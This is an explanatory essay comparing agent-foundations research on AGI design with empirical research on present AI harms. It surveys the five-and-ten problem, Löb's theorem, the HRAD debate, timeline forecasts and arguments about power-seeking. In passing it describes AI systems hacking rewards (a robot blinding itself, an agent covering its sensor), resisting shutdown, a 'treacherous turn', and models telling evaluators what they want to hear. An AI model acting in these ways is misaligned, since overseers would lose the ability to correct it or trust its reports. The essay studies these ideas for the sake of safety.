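# Whether Safety Effort Should Go to AGI Design Research or to Near-Term AI Impact Research

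## The two kinds of research and how they came to be rivals

People who want artificial intelligence (AI) to be safe disagree about what to study first. Some work on the theory of how a very capable future system ought to reason and decide. Others measure how systems already used by companies, courts and hospitals affect people. The two camps use different methods and judge progress differently, and since about 2015 members of each have argued in print that the other's problems get too much attention.

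Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a future kind of AI that would match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual tasks, whereas a chess program does so in only one domain. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. AGI design research is mostly mathematical and philosophical work on how an AGI should reason and how to build a safe one. One branch, agent foundations, seeks a mathematical account of how agents form beliefs, make decisions and reason about themselves. Near-term impact research is empirical work on how AI systems already in use, or soon to be, affect people and institutions.

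### One example of each

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, did much of the work on agent foundations and called its core programme highly reliable agent design. Two of its researchers, Demski and Garrabrant (2019), begin *Embedded Agency* by criticising the standard theory of rational choice, which treats an agent like someone playing a video game. The player sits outside the game, presses buttons, sees the results on the screen, and can compare all the possible inputs and pick the best. A robot, however, is part of the world it acts on and smaller than that world, and its own decision is one more fact about the world. Their "five-and-ten problem" shows how much trouble this last fact causes.

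An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and money is all that matters. The agent is a short program that can read its own source code and that of its tiny universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The program searches at length for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the five it gets x, and if it takes the ten it gets y". If it finds such a proof with x larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. With enough search time, the program always finds such a proof and takes the five, which is surprising because the ten really does pay ten.

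The cause is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. For any statement P, if one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then one can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", this is □(□P → P) → □P. Now let P be "if the agent takes the five it gets five, and if it takes the ten it gets nothing", and suppose that a proof of P exists. The agent's search finds the proof, and the agent takes the five because five is more than nothing. That makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because classical logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false, and "the agent takes the ten" is false. So a proof of P would make P true. The agent's own proof system can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and the agent takes the five instead of the ten.

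Thinking longer does not help, because the agent makes its conclusion true by acting on it. An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs fails differently. If it is certain that it will not take the ten, it gives that action a probability of zero, and calculating what would follow from the action then requires dividing zero by zero.

This research involves no data and no existing product. The puzzle tests theories of good decision-making, and a theory that cannot get an agent to pick up the larger bill is unfinished. Research of this kind continues. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, is about AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs up every computable environment it might be in, and about the most direct way of placing such an agent inside its own world.

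Near-term impact research, by contrast, includes work such as a 2016 investigation in which journalists led by Julia Angwin reported racial bias in software that evaluates people in the American criminal justice system. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) treats the case as typical of near-term concerns. Investigators can compare the scores given to real defendants with what those people went on to do. The finding concerns one tool in particular places, and a court that uses the tool could act on it immediately.

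These two kinds of research differ somewhat from the two communities known as AI safety and AI ethics. The AI safety community focuses on misaligned or otherwise dangerous advanced systems, while the AI ethics community focuses on present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the contrast as one between alignment as a problem of control and alignment as a problem of justice. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the vocabulary of the two literatures. Bias, fairness, labour conditions and the environment are far more prominent on the ethics side. Methods specific to the safety side include mechanistic interpretability (working out what the parts of a neural network compute), machine unlearning (removing something a model has learned) and monitoring the reasoning a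 model writes before it answers. These methods all require a trained model, so much of what is now called AI safety is neither AGI theory nor the study of social effects.

### Experiments on present models for the sake of later ones

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set out an early programme for that middle kind of research. It is about accidents, in which a system designed for some task does harm that its designer never intended. The researchers wanted problems "ready for experimentation today", and they illustrated five of them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

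A robot with a badly chosen objective may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (a negative side effect). If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision (reward hacking). A robot with the right objective that can seldom check with people needs some other way to tell a stray phone from a stray candy wrapper before throwing either out (scalable oversight). A robot with the right objective but poor beliefs about the world may experiment with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), or use harsh methods in an office because they worked on a factory floor (a failure under distributional shift, where the conditions of use differ from those in training).

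The discussion of the vase illustrates the programme's method. Nobody can list every object that a robot should leave alone, so one might penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings. If the change is measured from the starting state, though, the robot will also resist changes made by others. One could instead measure the difference from what would have happened had the robot stood still, but a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box cannot safely just stop. This is armchair reasoning, not so far from MIRI's, but Amodei and colleagues also proposed experiments for each of the five problems. For distributional shift, they suggested training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and then making it report its uncertainty accurately on noisy or accented speech, where the recognisers of the time were usually confidently wrong.

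"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" said that MIRI had studied some of the same issues "at a more philosophical level" and had not focused much on modern machine learning. It listed privacy and fairness as related problems that were urgent and promising but outside its scope. It argued that talk of superintelligent agents could lead to needlessly speculative discussion, whereas experiments on practical problems in current systems would probably be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. A better speech recogniser is worth having in any case, but experiments on it cannot settle whether the lessons carry over to a far more capable system.

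### How the quarrel grew

The disagreement is older than any of these programmes. Baum traces one side to the first decades of AI, when researchers such as Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good expected machines to reach human-level thinking soon. Good warned in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intellect far behind. The early predictions failed, funding and enthusiasm shrank, and most researchers moved to narrow systems that did one thing well. Human-level AI became an awkward topic, and Baum quotes the AI researcher Nils Nilsson on colleagues who feared "losing our respectability" by working on it.

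MIRI began outside that mainstream. It started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to a history Open Philanthropy gave when it made the institute a grant in 2016. For several years its staff mostly wrote for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and co-hosted a conference called the Singularity Summit. As early as 2001, they were writing at length about what is now called the alignment problem, when very few others were. In 2013 the institute took its present name and turned to technical research. By then it had a research agenda (a set of linked problems, with a stated reason why solving them would help) called agent foundations, which it has since closed. It added a second agenda, on machine learning, in May 2016, a month before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared.

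By then, deep learning had begun to produce systems that worked, which drew attention to present applications and made predictions about the distant future look less far-fetched. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and several celebrities took up its warnings.

The reaction was quick. In spring 2015 the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, mocked believers in a coming superintelligence as a church. He granted that humanity would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but said the same was true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. The paper argues that logical possibility is no reason to expect something, and that a curve that looks exponential can flatten. Floridi wrote that nobody had any idea how to begin engineering a true artificial intelligence, and called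 worrying about one "irresponsibly distracting" and a preoccupation of rich societies. He also dismissed the opposite church, which holds that computers can never think and that there is therefore nothing to discuss.

Floridi's argument about plausibility relied on the engineering of 2015 and has held up less well than his argument about priorities, which was broader than people usually remember. He listed famine, poverty, terrorism and environmental disaster as the neglected evils, and his worry about technology was that people would misuse it. Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, made the charge specific to AI. In a 2016 *New York Times* article quoted by Baum, she called the hand-wringing over superintelligence a distraction from "the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", above all discrimination by machine-learning systems.

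Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who had founded Google's Open Research group, built an institution around that position. On 7 July 2016 they co-chaired a symposium in New York with the Obama White House and New York University's Information Law Institute. The AI Now Institute's *2016 symposium* page lists its four areas as inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare. About 100 experts spent a day discussing them in private, and the *AI Now 2016 Report* followed, with recommendations for people who produce, use and govern AI "in the near-term". The organisers meant the next five to ten years, according to NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016).

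The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Another researcher, Oren Etzioni, suggested that AI more than 25 years away was not worth attention. Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe replied that it could deserve attention.

Baum named the two sides "presentists", who think attention should go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who think it should go to the potential for radically transformative long-term AI. In his account, some futurists simply want to build general intelligence, the field's original grand dream. Others start from the ethical view that all lives count equally, including future ones. Because there may be vastly more future lives, they argue, even a small chance of a catastrophe that would prevent them outweighs most present concerns. Presentist researchers tend to prefer work that they can test and that their colleagues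 will respect. Baum noted the irony that the principle of equality behind opposition to racial bias also leads some futurists to rank racial bias below problems that may be centuries off. He proposed redrawing the line so that people who care about AI's effects on society, near or distant, would stand together against those who pursue AI only for its intellectual interest.

Others later tried to reconcile the two sides. Viktoriya Krakovna, writing for the Future of Life Institute (2018), saw little trade-off between them in funding or talent. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the divide a mistake. They argued in the abstract that researchers with long-term worries should look to the present, because the policies, collaborations and lines of research that people settle on now could shape what happens much later. Those with short-term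 worries could in turn use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning.

### Several distinctions under one label

Both proposals keep the two labels. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) challenged the labels themselves in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. They collected published definitions and found that writers often used one criterion for "near-term" and another for "long-term". A 2017 career guide by Miles Brundage, for instance, defined near-term issues as those society is grappling with today and long-term issues as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced, so an issue could easily be both.

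Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four questions that a researcher has to answer: whether to study current systems or much more advanced ones (capabilities), whether to look at immediate effects on society or much later ones (impacts), whether to prefer well-understood issues or accept speculative ones (certainty), and whether to attend to harms of every size or give priority to the largest (extremity). Each answer is a matter of degree. The answers are also correlated, since anyone who looks for the most extreme outcomes will probably have to accept some speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension between extremity and certainty drives much of the hostility.

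Capabilities and impacts both involve time, so they are easy to confuse. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality. This question concerns the distant effects of present systems, and any answer to it is speculative. They think that sorting all research into two kinds had led researchers to neglect such questions and to misread each other. Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon, but Bostrom's argument never depended on its being soon. They actually disagreed about how important the problem is and whether anyone can usefully work on it in advance.

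Method cuts across all four dimensions. Theory can address systems already in use, such as the federal aircraft collision avoidance system, which Amodei and colleagues say others have worked to verify mathematically in full. Their own programme shows that experiments can address more than present harms. Theoretical work can also produce certain results. The result in the five-and-ten problem is as certain as anything in logic, though its bearing on machines that people will build is speculative. A critic who calls AGI design research abstract, remote and speculative has made three complaints, each of which needs its own evidence.

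### Forecasts for 2027

A simpler problem with the time labels is that AGI may now count as near-term AI. When Baum (2016) described the dispute for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he wrote that superintelligent machines "may be decades or centuries away". In a plain-language summary of his later paper, he defines near-term AI as AI that already exists or "could be built within a small number of years".

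The newest forecast to that effect comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will more likely than not arrive during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone covers only AI research, so it falls short of AGI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, which would be AGI on any ordinary definition.

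Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues translate the estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%, even in their most aggressive model. Simple extrapolations of several trends now give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher.

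Forecasts of this kind change a lot. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the same group, had 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, with median dates somewhat later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated programmer moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that little had changed. An earlier Redwood Research post, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, put the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at around 6%, though for a tighter deadline and a different milestone. The November forecasters say they published in a hurry and could not establish why their previous model had missed.

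The labels are a problem as long as the November forecast is a serious possibility, even if it turns out to be wrong. The five to ten years that the AI Now organisers were considering in 2016 have already passed. An economist who starts a five-year study of AI and employment today is doing near-term impact research by any definition, yet on these forecasts most of the study period would come after AGI arrives.

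## The arguments for putting each kind first

### Understand first, build afterwards

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, tried to write down why MIRI prioritized highly reliable agent design (HRAD). He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours on detailed versions of the argument, but these did not capture MIRI's views very well or persuade Open Philanthropy's staff. Dewey therefore used a simple version with three premises and a conclusion.

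1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact on the world, and in many plausible cases nobody will be able to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Nobody has a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. Without one, designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to leave the system catastrophically misaligned.
4. So building advanced AI without such an account will probably end in catastrophe, and people should understand first and build afterwards.

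This argument rests on the record of basic science rather than on a specific account of how the system would go wrong. Faraday, Maxwell and Turing worked on things that puzzled them and found important truths that would have been hard to predict, and engineers now depend on some of them.

Nate Soares of MIRI called this a decent summary but reworded premise 3, because he did not think that an AGI's code had to be free of bugs. He was worried about early design choices that look small but make the finished system extremely hard to align. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the front. Decades later, that choice still causes security holes. Soares also expected that most serious flaws would produce a system that did not work or one whose misalignment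 was obvious. In the second case, the danger is that the team cannot fix the problem in any reasonable time. His wording makes premise 3 easier to believe, but it makes the argument depend on how much time the builders will have.

### What the theory is supposed to do

Dewey's version does not explain how a theory of reasoning would make any actual system safer. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) reviewed papers and forum posts, consulted researchers, and found four explanations that people had often confused with one another.

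The most modest argument, incidental utility, is that the theory is of some use to AI safety, whatever else people work on. Wei Dai, for instance, has argued that decision theory helps people understand the failures that a flawed decision procedure could cause. This argument is easy to defend, but it isn't a reason to put the theory first.

Deconfusion is MIRI's word for moving from confused to coherent thinking about a subject, as mathematicians once did with infinity. On this view, researchers are still confused about agents, about what would have happened had an agent chosen differently, and about how to reason without having worked out all the consequences of one's beliefs, and clearing this up would help people foresee, detect and fix safety problems even if no exact theory came of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI compared working without this understanding to building a Moon rocket without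 calculus or Newtonian physics. Abram Demski, one of the two MIRI researchers behind the five-and-ten problem, doubts that there is a "true rationality" to discover, but he works on agent foundations because safety work seems fairly hopeless to him while people are this confused.

The other two explanations require an exact theory. Under precise specification, the theory would let people build an agent from the ground up and know how it reasons. Under prediction, it would let them roughly predict what any agent will do, including a neural network that nobody understands. Rice and Manheim put the difference in logical notation. Let P(x) mean "we can understand and predict, to our satisfaction, how AI system x will act". Precise specification aims at ∃x P(x), meaning that P holds for at least one advanced system, while prediction aims at ∀x P(x), meaning that it holds for all of them. The difference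 matters a great deal if the first AGI comes out of ordinary machine learning, because a theory that makes one safe design possible doesn't help if a company has trained a different one.

Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for prediction, though critics often assumed this was the goal. John Wentworth, another safety researcher, does pursue it. He compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics. Quantum mechanics in principle determines everything a gas will do, but nobody can predict much of interest from it without that higher-level theory.

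A theory is "precise" in this sense if people can build at least two further levels on top of it. Rice and Manheim's example is economics, to the extent that economists have managed to explain markets in terms of individual preferences, and inflation and recessions in terms of markets. An imprecise theory is more like a good analogy, useful where it applies but too weak to build on.

They then reduce the case for making HRAD a top priority to a logical expression, which in slightly shortened form is:

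AI safety matters **and** machine-learning safety research is unlikely to succeed **and** (an imprecise theory helps **or** (a precise theory exists **and** it helps) **or** a theory can predict arbitrary agents)

The part in brackets gives the theorists three ways to be right, so refuting one does not refute their case. But the condition about machine-learning safety is outside the brackets. If experiments on trained systems can do what the theory is meant to do, the theory is redundant, however good it is. Dewey's own main doubt was about this condition. He thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

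### Objections to each step

Premise 1, that AI will have a huge and uncorrectable impact, fails if human-level AI is impossible. The forecasts for 2027 make it hard to rely on human-level AI being impossible.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, whose argument Rice and Manheim summarise, objects to premises 2 and 3 together. He argues that people competent enough to design an advanced AI would also be competent enough to test it, so they would catch their mistakes, and that an AI intelligent enough to cause a catastrophe would be intelligent enough to understand what its instructions meant. The point about testing does not answer Soares's worry, which was about mistakes that a team catches too late in the design to undo.

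Doubts about premise 2 also come from inside the field. In *We are confused about agency*, Cole Wyeth (2026) calls the claim in his title a common "membership signal" in the research culture around MIRI. He is deeply engaged in that culture himself, and he is not sure the claim is true. The gap that the five-and-ten problem exposes is only weak evidence that engineers will build dangerous systems.

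Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, rejects premise 3, that small mistakes are likely to be catastrophic. He argues that an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of it killing them. He thinks a system with a somewhat wrong idea of human wishes will still ask its users what to do and avoid manipulating them, which lets them correct its remaining mistakes. A wide range of good-enough behaviours would therefore, in his view, lead to the right one. Dewey added that a dangerous lack of understanding would probably cause some informative failures in earlier, weaker systems. He conceded that some failures would not show up early, especially the "treacherous turn" that Bostrom described, which appears only once a system is very capable.

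Several objections concern the conclusion that theory is the right response to these problems. Christiano expects good reasoning to be messy in its details, and Rohin Shah expects MIRI's theories to remain imprecise. If either is right, theory cannot be as exact as specification and prediction require. Richard Ngo accepts that people are confused but points out that experiments on machine learning, or cognitive psychology, might also reduce the confusion. Dewey could find no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for reasoning to repair or design a real AI system, and he suspected that such axioms would take too many resources to apply. Dai worries instead that the theory could work and make AI more capable sooner, leaving less time for alignment, and he gave this as a reason for giving up decision theory himself.

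### The case for near-term impact research

The case for near-term research has a similar shape, though its supporters seldom write it out in steps.

1. AI systems already in use are harming people, and investigators can identify the victims.
2. Other people can examine the same systems, so errors in the research come to light.
3. Remedies leave behind laws, regulators and habits of oversight that people will also need for later, more powerful systems.
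4. So this work does good whatever the future brings, and it should come first.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make the case on behalf of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They say they take long-term risks seriously but object to making AGI the sole focus. Their programme consists of tools for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights, research on how people use language models in particular places, and investigations into data centres, discrimination and the working conditions of people who train AI. They hope today's decisions will leave "institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives", which is premise 3.

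They spend much of their paper attacking the rival case. They accuse its supporters of technological determinism for treating AGI as a fact to plan around instead of something governments might promote or prevent. This is a fair objection to premise 1 of Dewey's argument. Even the November forecast of an automated AI researcher in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development very much.

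The other main target of Loi and colleagues is longtermism, the priority for future lives that Baum found among some futurists. Suppose a trillion people could live in the future, and a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. In expectation, the project saves 10¹² × 10⁻⁶ = 1,000,000 lives, which hardly any hospital could match. Loi and colleagues reply that this probability is not a measured frequency, like how often a coin lands heads. Researchers get such figures by asking experts for their opinions on something unprecedented. They also argue that dignity and basic rights are not quantities that a large enough number can outweigh, so using a method that admits only quantities settles the question in advance.

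The objection to invented precision is sound, but it also applies to their own premise 3. They describe a chain in which human rights violations erode democracy, eroded democracies fail to coordinate, and societies that cannot coordinate cannot deal with existential threats. They call this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, which is also a subjective probability, even without a number. Rice and Manheim observe that a plan is weaker the more assumptions it needs, and this chain needs every link to hold.

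The rest of the near-term case does not depend on the chain. An audit of a hiring tool can help the people the tool rejected even if it does nothing for democracy, while a theory of agency that turns out to be wrong, or right but unusable, helps nobody. The step from premise 1 to the conclusion is weaker. If a harm is certain, that is a reason to act on it, but not always a reason to do more research. Priorities depend on marginal value, meaning the good that the next unit of money or labour would do, and sometimes a court case would do more about a known harm than another study would.

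The forecasts also change the case for AGI design research. If AGI might arrive in 2027, the people at risk are alive now, and the case no longer depends on counting a trillion future people. Loi and colleagues' objections to longtermist arithmetic do not apply to this version of the case, and an appeal to rights does not weaken it, because the people an AGI might harm also have rights.

### Testing a system that has no defined purpose

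Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres go further than AlgorithmWatch in their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, arguing that nobody can make AGI safe because nobody has said what it is for. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, engineers can use standard principles to evaluate a system with specific applications, but they cannot properly test an undefined one.

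Testing a bridge or a drug requires specifying what it should do, for whom and under what conditions, then checking it under those conditions and some margin beyond them. A system meant for any task has no such specification, so no set of tests is complete. Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports the conclusion that attempting to build an "everything system" is inherently unsafe and that researchers should build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

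They also cite the disagreement over what AGI means. Globaia lists four of the definitions, including OpenAI's "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and a textbook's universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that talk of AGI has mired the field in controversy instead of giving it shared goals. But the vagueness of the word is a separate problem from the breadth of the system. Once a company has trained a model, people can examine that specific model, whatever they call it, but the range of things people will do with it remains open.

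Gebru and Torres also trace the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century eugenics, through a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether that label is informative. The argument about testing does not depend on whether it is.

The obvious objection is that it is too late to choose narrower systems, because millions of people already use general-purpose language models. Loi and colleagues themselves say that highly capable models "already demand urgent governance". Regulators have to deal with these models even if developers should have given them a narrower purpose.

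People can also test such a system one use at a time. During regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, AlgorithmWatch tested the safeguards meant to stop language models from spreading election misinformation. The safeguards did not reliably recognise regional candidates. The test gave a clear result, but it also supports Gebru and Torres, because somebody had to think of regional candidates before anyone could test for them. The result disproves the strong claim that nobody can usefully test a general system, but it is still true that passing any number of tests does not show the system to be safe in every use.

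The weaker claim, that no list of tests can cover everything an AGI might do, does not by itself favour near-term research. MIRI's theorists would agree with it, and they see it as a reason to want a theory. Gebru and Torres differ from them mainly in thinking that people should not build AGI at all.

### Whether capable systems would seek power

Premise 3 of Dewey's argument requires a reason to think a mistake would be catastrophic. The usual reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would all seek it. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026) that the leading defences of this idea establish far less than the premise needs.

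Thorstad separates three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that power would help agents with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue it. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. People often argue for Goal Realization and then assume the other two. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

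#### The informal argument

The most common informal argument is that people will soon deploy misaligned agents and that misaligned agents would seize power. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A catastrophe would require a system that puts far too little weight on avoiding disempowering people, or one that values something else enough to outweigh that.

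Thorstad accepts that training can give systems the wrong goals. Researchers rewarded one agent for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he says these systems were very simple, and that language models understand far more about what people want. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the same goal and asked whether it would consider doing this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

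#### The theorem

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to prove something more general. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward R. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step. The power of a state s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the agent's average ability to collect future reward across the reward functions it might have.

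The theorem applies when the futures open from one state include a copy of those open from another, with the states relabelled. The first state then has at least as much power as the second under most ways of shuffling the rewards. A companion theorem shows that moving to the state with more options also tends to be the best action.

Shutdown is the important case because an agent can't leave it. Suppose a very patient agent can either shut down forever or enter a room with two places where it can stay forever. Three different rewards can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so the agent prefers the room in the other four. With more places in the room, the share of assignments in which the agent prefers the room grows.

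Thorstad first objects that Turner and colleagues' result is about avoiding shutdown. It would help explain why people could not stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but it does not show that systems would try to. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would also gather resources at others' expense, but they give little argument for this.

His second objection is a counterexample that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and from which it can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rooms, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. If this predicts what an agent would really do, engineers have an easy fix for dangerous AI. If it does not, because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the number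 of states does not predict behaviour in the original case either.

Thorstad's third point is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but that does not mean he nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options multiplies the number of orderings that would lead him to do harm, but does not make him more dangerous. Training similarly selects some values over others, which the theorem does not account for.

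#### The best reply

The Dreamland example greatly weakens the theorem as evidence of catastrophe. It weakens the informal argument less, because GPT-4o's answer shows that the model can produce the answer people want to hear, not what it would do with the power to act. Thorstad himself says that a system that wished to disempower humanity would hardly announce its plans.

A stronger argument starts from one of the ways Soares says AGI might fail. A system's real objective could match the intended one while the system is weak, then diverge from it as the system grows more capable. If that is the danger, weak models will behave well. Thorstad also expects them to behave well, so their good behaviour is not evidence for one view over the other.

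The standard he sets may also be too high. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns "a wide range of intelligent agents", whereas Joe Carlsmith, whose argument he is criticising, claims only that some misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways. If companies deploy a great many systems, a rare failure might be enough.

Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments do not establish the catastrophe. He is right, but this does not show that it is improbable. Dewey's premise 3, that catastrophic misalignment is likely, now looks too strong. "A serious possibility" is easier to defend and could still justify a good deal of research, but it does not show that nothing else is nearly as important. Thorstad concludes that doubts about speculative threats make work on immediate harms, poverty and global health relatively more attractive.

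### Whether there is time for slow theory

Someone could accept all three of Dewey's premises and still object that there is too little time to develop a theory of agency before AGI is built. If AGI is a year or two away and the theory needs decades, people should work on something that will be ready in time.

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, replied that people need not finish the theory. AI systems that can do research will be able to continue it, but people can direct them well only towards research that somebody already partly understands. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda can serve as a prompt. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations, since interpretability and AI control (ways of limiting the damage that an untrustworthy model could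 do) may be useful soon anyway.

In the discussion of the post, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that somebody has to decide to run the research. If the heads of an AI company do not respect an agenda, their automated researchers will probably never work on it, so theorists should put more effort into being credible. John Wentworth disagreed, arguing that no company stays far ahead of the others and that outsiders can put the same questions to publicly available models. Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies control the computing power and would keep more of it for themselves once research was automated. Thane Ruthenis added that they might stop offering their best models to the public, and that when progress is fast, a 90-day lead could be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

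Charbel-Raphaël, another participant, accepted that half a theory is better than none but guessed that short timelines cut its usefulness about tenfold. He argued that work on it takes time away from existing models and policy, and that a mistaken theory could do harm by leading the AI researchers astray. He also suspected motivated reasoning, since the argument lets theorists carry on as before.

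His guess can be used to show how much depends on the forecasts. Suppose theory is worth 1 if people have time to finish it and 0.1 if AI arrives first, and the chance of AI arriving first is 75%. The expected value is then 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.325, or about a third of the full value. More than three quarters of that third comes from the scenario in which AGI is late. David Manheim, who co-wrote a catalogue of the arguments for HRAD, defended Nesov partly by arguing that superintelligence could be a long way off even if an early form of AGI comes soon, and that people tend to treat their most likely scenario as certain.

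This sum treats work in both scenarios as equally important, which is disputed. *Broad Timelines* lists three arguments for concentrating on short timelines: fewer people are preparing for them, they are riskier, and a world that has not changed much is easier to plan for. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, replies that such arguments leave out major considerations in favour of longer timelines. If work in the short scenario matters twice as much as work in the long one, the surviving share of the theory's value falls from about a third to about a quarter.

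The most serious difficulty with Nesov's proposal, raised by several participants, is that an AI capable of finishing the theory might itself be misaligned. People would then be asking an unreliable system how to make systems reliable. Mathematics offers partial protection, because a computer can check a proof no matter who wrote it. But a proof checker can't verify that a definition of "agent" or "aligned" matches what people meant by the word. People would have to settle those definitions before handing the proof work to an AI, and the definitions have been the hardest part of agent foundations to get right.

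## What AGI design theory has produced and how it can be tested

Agent foundations has produced definitions, theorems, and proofs that certain combinations of desirable properties are impossible. Other mathematicians can check the proofs. It is much harder to check whether engineers can learn anything about the machines they will build from a theorem about an idealised agent. Researchers disagree about whether experiments could help.

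### The main problems

Most of the theory concerns four problems that arise because a real agent is a program running inside the world it acts on.

One problem is how an agent can model a world that includes the agent itself. AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, cannot run on any computer. It therefore does not consider any world that contains AIXI, but the usual proofs that it learns well assume that it considers the true environment. A real agent has a milder version of this problem whenever it has to predict itself or something as complex as itself.

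Another problem is how to decide when other systems can copy or predict the agent. In what philosophers call Newcomb's problem, a predictor that has studied the agent's program leaves $1,000 in a clear box. It has also put $1 million in a closed box, but only if it expects the agent to take the closed box alone. The money is already in place when the agent chooses, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. But if the predictor is reliable, agents that take both get $1,000 and agents that take one get $1 million. Nobody can predict a person that well, but anyone with a copy of a program can run it and see what it does. To choose sensibly, the agent has to consider what would have happened if its program had produced a different output. If the program has only one possible output, that means reasoning about a logical impossibility, which is also where the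 agent in the five-and-ten problem goes wrong.

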